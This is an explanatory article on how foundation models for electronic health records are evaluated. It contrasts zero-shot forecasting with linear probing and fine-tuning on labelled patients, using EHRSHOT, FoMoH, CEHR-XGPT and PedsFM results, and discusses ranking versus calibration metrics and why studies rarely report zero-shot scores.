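# Zero-shot evaluation of foundation models for electronic health records: what fine-tuning benchmarks leave untested

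## Electronic health record models and the ways to get a prediction from them

Zero-shot evaluation of a foundation model for electronic health records tests how well the model predicts a patient outcome without having been trained on labelled examples of that outcome. An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital medical record. Some of it is free text and images, but the models mostly use the structured part: timestamped codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results. Developers pretrain an EHR foundation model on the records of many patients before choosing which outcomes it should predict. They hope that one model can then serve many tasks, such as predicting death in hospital, readmission or the onset of a new disease.

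*BEHRT* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2020) describes an early model of this kind, trained on the diagnoses of 1.6 million British patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the Comet models, which Epic Systems, an American company that sells record software to hospitals, built from the records of 118 million patients. Epic's model of August 2026, described in *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), has 4.3 billion parameters and covers children as well as adults.

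A task label is the known answer for one patient on one task, such as "readmitted within 30 days". The main benchmarks give the model task labels before scoring it, so their scores mean something different from scores obtained without labels.

### From record to tokens

*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) describes each entry in a structured record as a timestamp, a code and sometimes a number. Most of these models, however, take in a single sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model takes in pieces of words. The table shows an invented patient's history before and after conversion to tokens.

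| Time | Entry in the record | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, 09:10 | Office visit begins | office visit start |
| 4 March, 09:10 | Diagnosis E11.65, type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar | E11 · 65 |
| 4 March, 09:40 | Haemoglobin A1c, 9.1% | 15–60 minutes · HbA1c · Q9 |
| 4 March, 09:42 | Order for A10BA02, metformin | A10 · BA · 02 |
| 20 July, 22:15 | Admission to hospital | 3–6 months · inpatient start |
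| 20 July, 23:05 | Creatinine, 1.7 mg/dL | 15–60 minutes · creatinine · Q9 |
| 21 July, 01:20 | Order for C03CA01, furosemide | 2–6 hours · C03 · CA · 01 |
| 25 July, 14:00 | Discharge | 3–7 days · inpatient end |

The eight entries have become twenty tokens. The scheme is a simplified version of the one that Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024) built for their model ETHOS in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer*. It splits long codes into meaningful parts, such as E11 for any type 2 diabetes and A10 for any drug used in diabetes. A laboratory result becomes the name of the test followed by a bin. Q9 means the value is in the ninth of ten bins, each holding a tenth of the training values for that test. ETHOS has 13 tokens for gaps in time, which replace the exact timestamps. It inserts none for a gap under five minutes, which is why the metformin order directly follows the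 haemoglobin result. For long gaps it repeats the six-month token, so 1.4 years becomes three of them. The sequence starts with a few tokens for details such as sex and age.

Binning discards information. With ten equal bins, a mildly raised result and a critical one can become the same token, so Nagarathnam and colleagues moved to 30 bins that are much finer at the extremes. Their model's errors in predicting laboratory values were 18 to 46% lower than its predecessor's, but the new model is also four times larger and takes in more kinds of data, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the finer bins. Other work still uses ten bins, for instance *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (October 2026).

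Designers also disagree about whether a test and its bin should be two tokens or one. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) fuses them, so "arterial oxygen saturation, lowest tenth" is a single token, and the comparison in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) favours fusing. The same comparison found that separate time tokens made predictions worse, while encoding time in each token's position helped a little. This counts against the ETHOS scheme, though perhaps not for every use. *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends time tokens for models that generate a patient's future, because such models can then predict when the next event happens as well as what it is, and a forecast for the next 30 days needs some way to track time.

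The order of tokens also needs care. Comet placed a laboratory result when staff took the sample. Curiosity places it when the result came back, so a prediction made in between cannot use a result that no doctor had yet seen. Diagnosis codes raise a similar problem because coders often finalize them only after the patient has left. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, dropped those codes when predicting events within the same hospital stay.

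### Three pretraining objectives

Pretraining needs no task labels because its targets come from the records themselves. In the lecture *Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Fries (2025) describes the three dominant kinds of target.

The first training task is to predict masked codes, and BEHRT is the standard example. Li and colleagues hid 12% of the diagnosis codes in each history, swapped another 1.5% for random ones, and trained the network to restore the originals. The network can use codes both before and after the missing one. If the invented patient's E11 were hidden, a model that also reads medication orders could infer it from the later metformin order, though BEHRT itself used only diagnoses and ages. The training produces a vector for each code, a list of numbers that summarises the code in the context of the whole history.

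ETHOS has the second kind of target, the next token. The network receives the history up to some point and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the token that came next by minimising the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all positions i, where xᵢ is the i-th token. The prediction for position i uses only the tokens before it. Comet and Curiosity use the same objective.

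MOTOR, a model from Stanford, is the usual example of the third, time to event. Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (*MOTOR*, 2023) trained it to predict, at each point in a patient's history, how long it would be until each of 8,192 codes next appeared. Many of those codes never appear before the record ends, but that is not evidence that the patient stayed well. MOTOR handles this with survival analysis, the branch of statistics for waiting times. It divides the future into periods and estimates for each period p a hazard λₚ, the rate at which the event occurs among patients who have not yet had it. The probability of reaching time t without the event is exp(−Σ λₚtₚ), where tₚ is the time spent in period p before t. A patient whose record ends after two years without the event therefore contributes only the information that the event did not occur in those two years. Steinberg and colleagues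 report that this objective beat next-code pretraining by 2.0% after they adapted both to particular tasks, and they suggest that predicting the next code does not directly capture events that lie years ahead.

### Four ways to predict a readmission

Suppose a hospital is discharging the invented patient on 25 July and wants to predict whether the patient will be readmitted by 24 August. The hospital can get a prediction from its pretrained model in several ways.

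Linear probing trains a logistic regression on the output of a frozen model. The hospital collects past discharges for which it knows whether the patient returned, runs each history through the model, and keeps the final vector h. It then fits the weights w and the constant b in the risk formula 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). ETHOS represents each token by 768 numbers, so a probe on a model of that size would have 769 values to fit. Probing requires labelled patients, usually hundreds or thousands, and every new task needs a new probe with new labels.

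In fine-tuning, the hospital also attaches a small classifier and supplies labelled discharges, but training changes weights in the network as well, and in full fine-tuning it can change all of them. Burkhart and colleagues did this with a one-billion-parameter model, at a much reduced learning rate and separately for each of four outcomes. Steinberg and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only the classifier on MOTOR, and report that full fine-tuning can be more accurate but takes more computing. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to predict an outcome that has no token, such as a finding that appears only in a radiologist's written note.

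Few-shot training uses one of these two methods with very few labels, say eight patients who came back and eight who did not, and the choice of method determines which weights change. For chatbots, "few-shot" instead means putting some solved examples into the prompt without changing any weights. ETHOS cannot take examples that way, and Renc and colleagues note that few-shot use of it would require fine-tuning. A large pretraining set does not guarantee good results from a few labels. Fries cites Med-BERT, a masked model trained on 28 million patients, which did worse than plain logistic regression when it had fewer than 500 labelled examples.

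Zero-shot prediction works without task labels and without changing the model's weights. The only inputs are the patient's history and a definition of the outcome in the model's tokens, which for readmission is an "inpatient start" less than 30 days after discharge. ETHOS and Comet generate many possible futures for the patient and use the share that contain the event as the predicted probability. EveryQuery is pretrained on millions of randomly composed questions about other patients' futures. It takes the question about the outcome as an input and returns a probability directly.

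The pretraining records of a zero-shot model contain many discharges followed by new admissions, but nobody labeled them as answers to the readmission task. Evaluating the model still requires labels showing which patients were readmitted, but evaluators use these only to score predictions the model has already made.

A next-token model can use all four routes. After "inpatient end" it already has a probability for each possible next token. Sampling one token, adding it to the history and repeating the process extends the record into August. A masked model can't extend a record this way. It was trained to fill gaps in a record that is mostly known on both sides, and at discharge there is nothing after the gap. One could add a blank at the end and have the model predict the missing code, but BEHRT would predict a diagnosis, because it has no token for an admission or for the passing of 30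 days. Fries notes that, in general, attention in both directions is good for summarising a sequence but not for generating the next event.

A masked model normally needs a trained classifier to make predictions. In *Extending BEHRT to UK Biobank*, Yildiz, Nenadic and colleagues (2026) still follow the original two steps of masked pre-training and then fine-tuning. The masked baseline in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) had to be fine-tuned separately for each condition and each time window.

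MOTOR sits in between, because it can in principle predict the time until any of its 8,192 codes appears without further training, but can't do so for outcomes outside that list. Steinberg and colleagues removed their test conditions from the list and then trained on labels, so their published scores come from probing and fine-tuning.

### Ranking and calibration

Each of these methods produces a predicted risk for each patient. The predicted risks can rank patients in the wrong order, and they can also be too high or too low.

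The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends only on the ranking. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging changes. Random ranking gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the frequency of the outcome, so an AUPRC of 0.3 is poor if a third of patients have the outcome but impressive if only 1% do.

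Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about ten in a hundred patients given a risk of 10% have the event. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Patients are grouped by predicted risk, and the ECE is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size.

Suppose ten patients at discharge have true readmission risks of 45, 40, 25, 20, 20, 15, 15, 10, 5 and 5%, which add up to two expected readmissions, and the first two patients on the list do return. A model predicts exactly double the true risk for every patient: 90, 80, 50, 40, 40, 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10%. In all sixteen pairs of a patient who returned and one who did not, the patient who returned has the higher predicted risk, so the AUROC and AUPRC are both 1. But the predictions add up to four readmissions,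 twice the number that occurred. With all ten patients in one group, the ECE is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

Halving every risk would correct the calibration without changing either ranking measure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cancer model. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would mean that no woman qualified for advanced surgery, but the AUROC and AUPRC would stay the same.

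If a hospital phones every patient whose risk is 25% or more, it will make seven calls using the doubled risks but three using the true ones. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a similar difference between two real models, both British scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk. The scores had almost the same AUROC (0.771 and 0.776) when other researchers tested them on two million patients. At the usual threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated score, QRISK2, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

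The two ranking measures can also differ widely. If one patient who stayed at home is at the top of the list of ten, just above the two who returned, the AUROC falls only to 14/16, or 0.875, while the AUPRC (computed as average precision) falls to 0.58. The gap can be far wider when outcomes are rare. Yildiz and colleagues' model ranked 9,217 possible diagnosis codes for each patient's next visit, with an AUROC of 0.953 but an average precision of 0.045.

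*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AUPRC is not generally better than the AUROC for rare outcomes, although many researchers conclude that it is. Using the AUPRC can also favour improvements for groups of patients in whom the outcome is more common. Because the AUPRC changes with the frequency of the outcome, it is poorly suited to comparing two hospitals with different readmission rates.

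Labels affect both how patients are ranked by risk and how large the predicted risks are. A probe or fine-tuned classifier learns from them which features of a patient's history are associated with readmission and how common readmission is at the hospital that supplied them. Its average predicted risk will therefore be about right for new patients from the same population, whatever the pretrained model would have predicted without labels. A zero-shot prediction has no such correction, so both the ranking and the size of the risks have to come from pretraining. A score obtained after training on labels reflects both the pretrained model and the labels, and only a test that withholds the labels can show how much of that score would remain without them.

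## How the main benchmarks test these models with labelled patients

The best-known benchmarks for EHR foundation models fit a classifier on labelled patients before scoring any predictions. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023), an early example, uses Stanford Medicine records. A larger benchmark from Columbia University follows nearly the same steps.

### From hospital records to a score

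Wornow and colleagues split 3.67 million Stanford patients into training, validation and test groups. The split has to be by patient rather than by hospital stay, because otherwise the pretraining data could include the later history of someone in the test group. They then pretrained CLMBR-T-base, a model with 141 million parameters, on the 2.57 million patients in the training group to predict the next code in a record.

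The researchers then define a task by setting which patients are eligible, when the prediction is made, what period it covers and what counts as the outcome. For readmission, EHRSHOT sets the prediction at 11:59 pm on the day of discharge, covers the next 30 days and excludes patients readmitted the same day. The invented patient with diabetes, discharged on 25 July, would get a prediction that night and the label "yes" if readmitted by 24 August.

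The next step is linear probing. The researchers take the frozen model's vector for each patient at the prediction time, fit a logistic regression to the training patients' vectors, and choose its settings on the validation patients. They then use the regression to compute risks for the test patients and compare those risks with the patients' actual outcomes.

### EHRSHOT

The EHRSHOT dataset covers 6,739 patients and 41.6 million coded events. It follows patients through all departments of the hospital, whereas most public datasets at the time came from intensive care. Three of its 15 tasks concern hospital operations (a stay of a week or more, readmission, transfer to intensive care), five concern abnormal laboratory results, and six concern the first diagnosis of a disease within a year of discharge. The remaining task is to predict the findings of a chest X-ray report.

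Wornow and colleagues varied the number of labels to find out how few a pretrained model needs. They trained on k patients with the outcome and k without, for eleven values of k from 1 to 128, and then on the whole training set. Each run also used k positive and k negative examples from the validation group to choose settings, so even the "one-shot" test used four labelled examples. They did not test k = 0, but later papers, including *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026), have tested language models on EHRSHOT tasks without labels.

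The comparison model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Its input was a count of how often each code appeared in the patient's history, with each specific code also counted towards its broader categories. CLMBR-T-base had the higher average AUROC in all four groups of tasks up to k = 64. At k = 1 both models learned almost nothing, and pretraining helped most clearly between 8 and 128 examples per class. With more labels the gap narrowed, and for new diagnoses the gradient boosting machine scored higher than CLMBR-T-base. Wornow and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict the next code is poor preparation for predicting a year ahead, or that a few codes are enough to predict some of these diseases once there are enough labels to identify those codes.

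Some tasks have too few positive cases for precise scores. Only 13 patients in the test group are later diagnosed with coeliac disease, so moving one or two of them up or down the ranking noticeably changes the AUROC.

The benchmark also doesn't measure calibration, since it reports only AUROC and AUPRC, which depend only on how a model ranks patients. Its design would also make calibration hard to interpret. To collect enough positive cases, Wornow and colleagues discarded many patients without the outcome whenever a condition was rare, so the frequencies in the dataset may not match those at Stanford. Few-shot training also distorts the predicted risks. A classifier fitted to equal numbers of positive and negative examples learns a base rate of 50%, but only 260 of the 2,189 test discharges in the readmission task (12%) led to a readmission. The balanced sample inflates the predicted odds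 by the ratio of negatives to positives, 1,929/260 or about 7.4. If the classifier is otherwise accurate, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has an actual risk of 12%, and a prediction of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of 35%.

### The Columbia benchmark

*FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger test on about six million patient records from Columbia's medical centre in New York. It compared six models on 14 tasks, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 labels. Three tasks cover hospital outcomes: death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. The other eleven cover diseases, including common ones such as hypertension and type 2 diabetes and rarer ones such as pancreatic cancer, lupus and chronic lymphoid leukaemia.

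*FoMoH* defines its tasks more strictly than EHRSHOT does. According to its code page, the readmission task includes only patients with at least two years of earlier history and a record that continues for 30 days after discharge. The invented patient, whose record begins in March, would not qualify. The disease definitions combine several kinds of evidence. Type 2 diabetes requires a diagnosis code plus either a diabetes drug or a raised haemoglobin A1c, and schizophrenia requires a recorded progression from psychosis in a patient aged 10 to 35.

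The researchers split patients into training, tuning and test groups in a 60:10:30 ratio. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the patients' vectors at the prediction time, using five-fold cross-validation, and scored it on the test group. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and boosted trees directly on counts of codes and summaries of laboratory values.

Two of the six models, CORE-BEHRT and CEHR-BERT, learned by filling in masked codes. MOTOR learned to predict the time to events. The other three, CEHR-GPT and models built on the Mamba and Llama architectures, learned to predict the next token, so they could in principle have produced forecasts without any labels. The paper tested all three with a trained classifier, like the other models, and reports no zero-shot results in its main text or appendices, although the code page describes Llama as a model for "zero-shot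 and generative clinical reasoning".

Unlike EHRSHOT, the Columbia benchmark measures calibration, performance on rare conditions and differences between groups of patients as well as overall ranking. The researchers took these measurements after fitting a logistic regression classifier to Columbia labels, so the results reflect the model and the classifier together. Good calibration means that the classifier's predicted risks matched the observed rates. Where the gap between two groups of patients is small, the classifier had been trained on labelled patients from both, and the gap could be much larger in the pretrained model's own forecasts.

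The benchmark's cross-hospital test also uses labelled patients. Pang and colleagues took a Mamba model that Stanford researchers had pretrained on Stanford records and fitted a classifier on top of it to Columbia patients. This tests whether the model's vectors still carry useful information at Columbia. It does not test zero-shot transfer, which would require the model's own predictions to be accurate at the new hospital. If Columbia readmits patients more often than Stanford, or records the same condition with a different code, the local classifier can adjust for much of the difference.

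A related Columbia experiment shows that the choice between linear probing and fine-tuning can change which model scores higher. Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, pretrained a next-token model on 2.6 million Columbia patients and compared it with MOTOR on six tasks. With linear probing, MOTOR had the higher AUROC on five of the six. After fine-tuning, CEHR-XGPT did better than the probed MOTOR on four. For predicting stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, fine-tuning raised CEHR-XGPT's AUROC from 0.741 to 0.783, against 0.763 for MOTOR. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers did not fine-tune MOTOR, citing an earlier finding that it gains little.

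### Comparing pretraining objectives

Other studies use labelled tests to compare ways of pretraining. In *Benchmarking of pre-training strategies for electronic health record foundation models*, Mataraso, D'Souza and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict which patients would have a major cardiac event within a year of receiving doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the heart. Of their 5,525 doxorubicin patients, 521 had such an event. They pretrained two networks on 405,679 other patients, one by masking codes and the other by predicting cardiac events. A third network had no pretraining. They then trained all three on the doxorubicin patients' labels, first for cardiac events and then for death.

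| Pretraining | Cardiac events: AUROC (AUPRC) | Death: AUROC (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 (0.14) | 0.79 (0.28) |
| Masked codes | 0.65 (0.15) | 0.81 (0.30) |
| Labelled cardiac events | 0.70 (0.23) | 0.78 (0.26) |

Pretraining on labelled cardiac events improved predictions of cardiac events but did slightly worse than no pretraining at predicting death. Masked pretraining gave small gains on both tasks, though with so few events a gain of 0.01 could easily be noise. Mataraso and colleagues recommend masked pretraining when the eventual task is unknown. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but the evidence is not strong because it comes from two tasks at one hospital.

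Their study also compared, before and after fine-tuning, the 50 codes that received the most attention, which is the weight a transformer gives to each part of its input. In the network that had already learned to predict cardiac events, 48 of the 50 stayed on the list, while in the masked network none did. Attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses, but the complete change in the masked network's list suggests that the fine-tuned predictor, which scored 0.65, is rather different from the one pretraining produced.

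None of the three networks provides a zero-shot result. The one pretrained on cardiac events might have predicted them in doxorubicin patients without further training, but it had already been trained on other patients' labels for that outcome.

### What a label-trained score measures

If a simple classifier on frozen vectors ranks patients well, the vectors must contain information about the outcome that a weighted sum can extract. This result is useful to a hospital that has labels and plans to train a classifier.

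Testing with labelled patients also lets researchers measure how many labels pretraining saves. EHRSHOT's curves show the number of examples at which a model trained from scratch catches up with a pretrained one. *PedsFM* (Chanci, Abed and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model of children's intensive care. With few training samples, probes on the model's vectors beat boosted trees trained directly on the records. For a disease with a few dozen known cases, this advantage may determine whether a usable classifier is possible.

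Researchers can also use a probe to compare models that have no other output in common. CEHR-BERT and CEHR-GPT both produce vectors, although only CEHR-GPT can simulate a patient's next month. When the patients, labels and classifier are the same, differences in score come mainly from the pretrained models, but they also depend on which vector the researchers extract. Chanci and colleagues compared the vector at the last position with an average over the whole record, and the average did better on all six of their tasks. Most tests of next-token models use the last position, so some may underestimate the models.

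### Why it does not determine the zero-shot score

EHRSHOT's results with the fewest labels cannot be used to estimate zero-shot performance. A probe trained on one example per class performs close to chance because its weights are close to arbitrary, and with no examples it has no weights. A zero-shot forecast instead comes from the part of the model that pretraining has already fitted to millions of records, so it could be far better than a one-shot probe, or worse than a probe trained on a hundred labels.

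A probe's predictions can differ from CLMBR-T-base's own because the two can weight the patient's vector h differently. The model scores a possible next code by multiplying h by a fixed vector e for that code, while a probe multiplies h by weights w fitted to the labels. Suppose h has just two entries, the first reflecting what will happen in the next few hours and the second how ill the patient is in the long run. If e for a hospital admission is (1, 0.1), the model's output depends mostly on the first entry.

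| Patient | h | Readmitted within 30 days | Model's own score, e·h | Probe's score with w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 3) | yes | 0.3 | 3 |
| B | (1, 2) | yes | 1.2 | 2 |
| C | (2, 0) | no | 2.0 | 0 |
| D | (0, −1) | no | −0.1 | −1 |

The model's own score ranks two of the four pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.5, while the probe ranks all four correctly. The vector already contained this information, but pretraining had weighted it for predicting the next code rather than the next month. A real forecast takes many steps instead of one, which gives long-term illness more chances to influence the result and errors more chances to accumulate.

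Pang and colleagues tested their CEHR-XGPT models on real patients both with and without labels, so the two approaches can be compared directly. The table gives results for their plain next-token version, which omits two extra training objectives about time. For the zero-shot test, they generated 50 possible futures for each of 5,000 randomly chosen test patients and counted how many of each patient's futures contained the outcome.

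| Task: AUROC (AUPRC) | Logistic regression on code counts | Linear probe | Fine-tuned | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days, heart failure patients | 0.641 (0.351) | 0.679 (0.376) | 0.695 (0.398) | 0.668 (0.358) |
| Heart failure at any time after a type 2 diabetes diagnosis | 0.779 (0.283) | 0.831 (0.383) | 0.833 (0.382) | 0.787 (0.269) |
| Bypass surgery within a year of a coronary disease diagnosis | 0.848 (0.333) | 0.906 (0.525) | 0.913 (0.571) | 0.900 (0.549) |

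On the bypass task, the probe's AUROC is 0.058 above that of the simple code counts, and the zero-shot forecast keeps about 90% of that gain. On the heart failure task, the probe gains almost as much, 0.052, but the zero-shot forecast keeps only about 15% of it, and the forecast's AUPRC is slightly below that of the code counts. The probe scores alone would not have been enough to predict this difference. The long horizon of the heart failure task is a plausible reason, though three tasks are too few to establish it.

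The extra objectives about time made almost no difference to the label-trained scores. The probe's AUROC for heart failure after diabetes, for example, was 0.831 with or without them. Yet Pang and colleagues report slightly better zero-shot forecasts with them on the two longer tasks, and the records that the models generated from scratch differed more clearly. Among real patients, 0.45% met a strict definition of three years' continuous treatment for high blood pressure, compared with 0.41% in records from the model with the extra objectives and 0.26% in records from the plain version. Generating whole records differs from forecasting for a particular patient, but both depend on the model's own output, which a probe bypasses.

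In PedsFM the gap changes direction. Chanci and colleagues pretrained the model on 65,228 hospital stays, then tested it both zero-shot and by training probes on its vectors with labelled patients. For death within seven days of admission, zero-shot prediction from 20 simulated futures per patient gave an AUROC of 0.868. Boosted trees trained on labels reached 0.952, and the probes came close to that. The same happened for the start of drugs that raise blood pressure, where the AUROC was 0.814 for zero-shot prediction and 0.949 for the trees.

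The order reversed for four abnormal laboratory results. For these, the researchers added the name of the test to the end of the record and read the probability of an abnormal value directly from the model's predicted distribution, instead of simulating a future. This gave AUROCs from 0.877 for high glucose to 0.988 for high bilirubin, better than the boosted trees. The probes did worse than both, even with all the labels. The model had learned to predict a laboratory value at that point in a record, and a probe's weighted sum of one averaged vector could not recover the same detail. Chanci and colleagues caution that the two groups of tasks also differ in how common the outcome is and how far ahead it lies, so the method of prediction may not explain the whole reversal.

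The gap between a trained probe and zero-shot answers is sometimes small. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) reports a test of a language model on cancer patients' records. A probe trained on 8,126 records had a mean AUROC of 0.868, only 0.011 above the model's zero-shot answers. A benchmark that reported only the probe would have been a good guide to the model's zero-shot ranking, but readers could not have known this without the zero-shot result.

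All these comparisons concern ranking. Training a probe on labels also corrects the size of the predicted risks, so a benchmark can report good calibration for the probe even if the pretrained model's own forecasts are twice as high as they should be. Training on EHRSHOT's balanced samples would cause the opposite problem, because the classifier would overstate risk whatever the pretrained model would have predicted.

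Labels also reflect the local definition of the outcome. Suppose 30 of 100 patients will receive a type 2 diabetes code in the coming year, but only 20 of them will also have the drug or laboratory result that the Columbia definition requires. A zero-shot forecast that counts generated futures with the code could predict the code perfectly and still give 30% when the rate under the benchmark's definition is 20%. A probe would learn the 20% rate from its training labels, along with some of the features that distinguish the ten patients who do not qualify. The zero-shot forecast could match the probe only if the rule for counting futures included the full definition and the model generated drugs and laboratory results realistically.

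## Why most studies stop at label-trained results

Before EHRSHOT and the Columbia benchmark appeared, researchers already tested EHR foundation models mainly with classifiers trained on labelled patients. Zero-shot tests have become much more common since 2024, but new studies still often report only label-trained results.

### How common the practice is

*The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 84 medical models published before March 2023. Fifty processed medical text. The other 34 learned from patients' histories, and 30 of those used structured codes. The review describes the output of these patient-history models as a vector that a second, task-specific model turns into a prediction. Almost all of the 34 had beaten older machine-learning methods on accuracy, and many had also needed fewer labels. The review recommends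 zero-shot tests as a way to measure how much labelling a model saves, but it gives no count of such tests.

Some of the older tests may have needed no task labels. In a post for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the same researchers note that the most popular task, apart from predicting yes-or-no outcomes, was predicting the next diagnosis code in a patient's history. A model pretrained to predict codes can do that directly. But the next code does not show whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days.

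*A scoping review of self-supervised representation learning for clinical decision making* (Zheng, Bensahla and colleagues, 2025) covered 46 studies from January 2019 to April 2024. Only 12 of these also appear in the earlier review, so their evidence is largely separate. Zheng and colleagues describe the same prediction procedure, in which researchers add a classifier to the pretrained model and train it on labelled data. Twelve studies used a small feedforward network as the classifier, eight used logistic regression and six used a recurrent network. At least one study differed, introducing Foresight, which Pang and colleagues group with ETHOS as a model built for zero-shot prediction. Five clinicians assessed Foresight's forecasts for 34 invented patients and found the forecasts clinically relevant for 33.

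McDermott's talk at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *Foundation Models for Structured Electronic Health Record Data*, dated the arrival of models capable of zero-shot prediction to "the past two years" and named ETHOS, CEHR-GPT and Comet. Guo and colleagues' systematic review in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (2026) found a similar change across 53 studies published up to October 2025. Early studies used the models only for their vectors, while later ones more often generated patient histories or did both. It is therefore safe to say that most studies up to early 2024 relied on label-trained results. The same is plausible for late 2026, but these sources do not establish it, and the review's abstract does not give the number of zero-shot tests.

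*Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data* (2026) continues the older practice of testing models only after training on labels. It compared two EHR foundation models, Med-BERT and CLMBR, with general language models on two tasks: predicting heart failure in patients with diabetes, and predicting pancreatic cancer. The researchers either fine-tuned each model or trained a simple classifier on its vectors. In a public dataset of 3,810 patients, 199 of them with pancreatic cancer, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.861 against 0.853 for Med-BERT, a difference that could easily be chance. Med-BERT's AUPRC was clearly higher, at 0.559 against 0.411. The best results overall came from other language models, which the researchers used only to produce vectors for a classifier, without fine-tuning them. The ranking therefore seems to depend partly on how researchers use the labels,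 and the comparison does not show how any of the models would have done without them.

Two recent papers show how divided current practice is. Both test models on four tasks from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records from Boston. In October 2026, *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* used zero-shot prediction as its main test, including for death in hospital and readmission to intensive care. In November, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, turned coded events into sentences, continued a language model's pretraining on them, and then fine-tuned it on labels for each task. A difference between the two papers' scores could come from the models or from the fine-tuning on labels.

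### Reasons that researchers give

The best-documented reason is that many older models could not make forecasts on their own. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, which introduces New York University's RAVEN model, notes that masked models and encoder-decoder models need a labelled dataset for each task.

The model types in Zheng and colleagues' review support this explanation. Thirteen of the 46 studies used autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct a record. Eight used networks that represent relationships between codes, patients or visits as a graph, and three used word embeddings, which give each code a fixed vector. None of these models, as usually trained, predicts what will happen to a patient next month. Of the 20 studies that used transformers, 12 trained them by masking codes.

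But this reason does not explain every case. The original CLMBR learned to predict each day's codes from those of earlier days, so it could forecast to some extent, yet researchers still used it as a source of vectors for classifiers. The Columbia researchers did the same with three next-token models in 2025.

A related difficulty was how to ask a model of coded records a question. A language model can take a question in words, but in 2023 Wornow and colleagues found no accepted equivalent for structured records. The one exception they found was a model that took a desired result, such as a normal haemoglobin A1c, and recommended drugs to achieve it. This difficulty has been much less of an obstacle since 2024, because researchers can now count outcomes in simulated futures or use a model such as EveryQuery.

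Researchers also openly cite convenience. According to the Stanford post, developers chose their tasks mainly because they were relatively simple to score automatically, not because they measured anything new about foundation models. A program can label a readmission, for example, by comparing two dates. Disease, death and readmission were the most common prediction targets in the studies that Zheng and colleagues reviewed. Automatic scoring is just as useful for a zero-shot test, so convenience explains the choice of tasks better than the decision to train on labels. Still, once a program has labelled 2,000 patients for scoring, labelling another 20,000 for training adds little work.

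Researchers also often cite restricted access to models and incompatible codes as reasons. Wornow and colleagues found that developers had released the weights of very few EHR models, because of privacy concerns and differences in how hospitals organise their data, while almost all medical language models had been released. Without the weights, an outside team that wants to check an EHR model has to train a new copy on local records.

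Lack of access to model weights makes independent tests of any kind rare, but it doesn't explain why studies stop at label-trained results, since fitting a linear probe also requires the weights. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024) tested a model that Stanford researchers had made available, using records from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and from MIMIC-IV. Even with the weights available, the study trained on local labels for all eight tasks.

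Differences in coding better explain the lack of zero-shot tests at new hospitals. Zheng and colleagues note that countries use different versions of the ICD diagnosis codes, and that billing rules can influence which code a hospital records. If a hospital records heart failure under a code the model has never seen, a risk estimate based on counting the familiar code in simulated futures will be wrong. A locally trained classifier can adjust for much of this, although unfamiliar codes in the patient's history still cause it problems. Only nine of the 46 studies tested a model on external clinical data, and in Guo and colleagues' later review the share was 26%. But incompatible codes can't explain why developers so rarely tried zero-shot prediction at the hospital that supplied the pretraining data.

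Gupta and colleagues' method reduces the dependence on codes, since a language model can read "heart failure" whatever code the hospital uses. They still fine-tuned it for each task. In ablations, which remove one component at a time, they found that both the continued pretraining and the fine-tuning mattered. The benefit of fine-tuning is a reason to use labels when they are available, separate from any problem with differing codes.

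### Causes inferred from the pattern of studies

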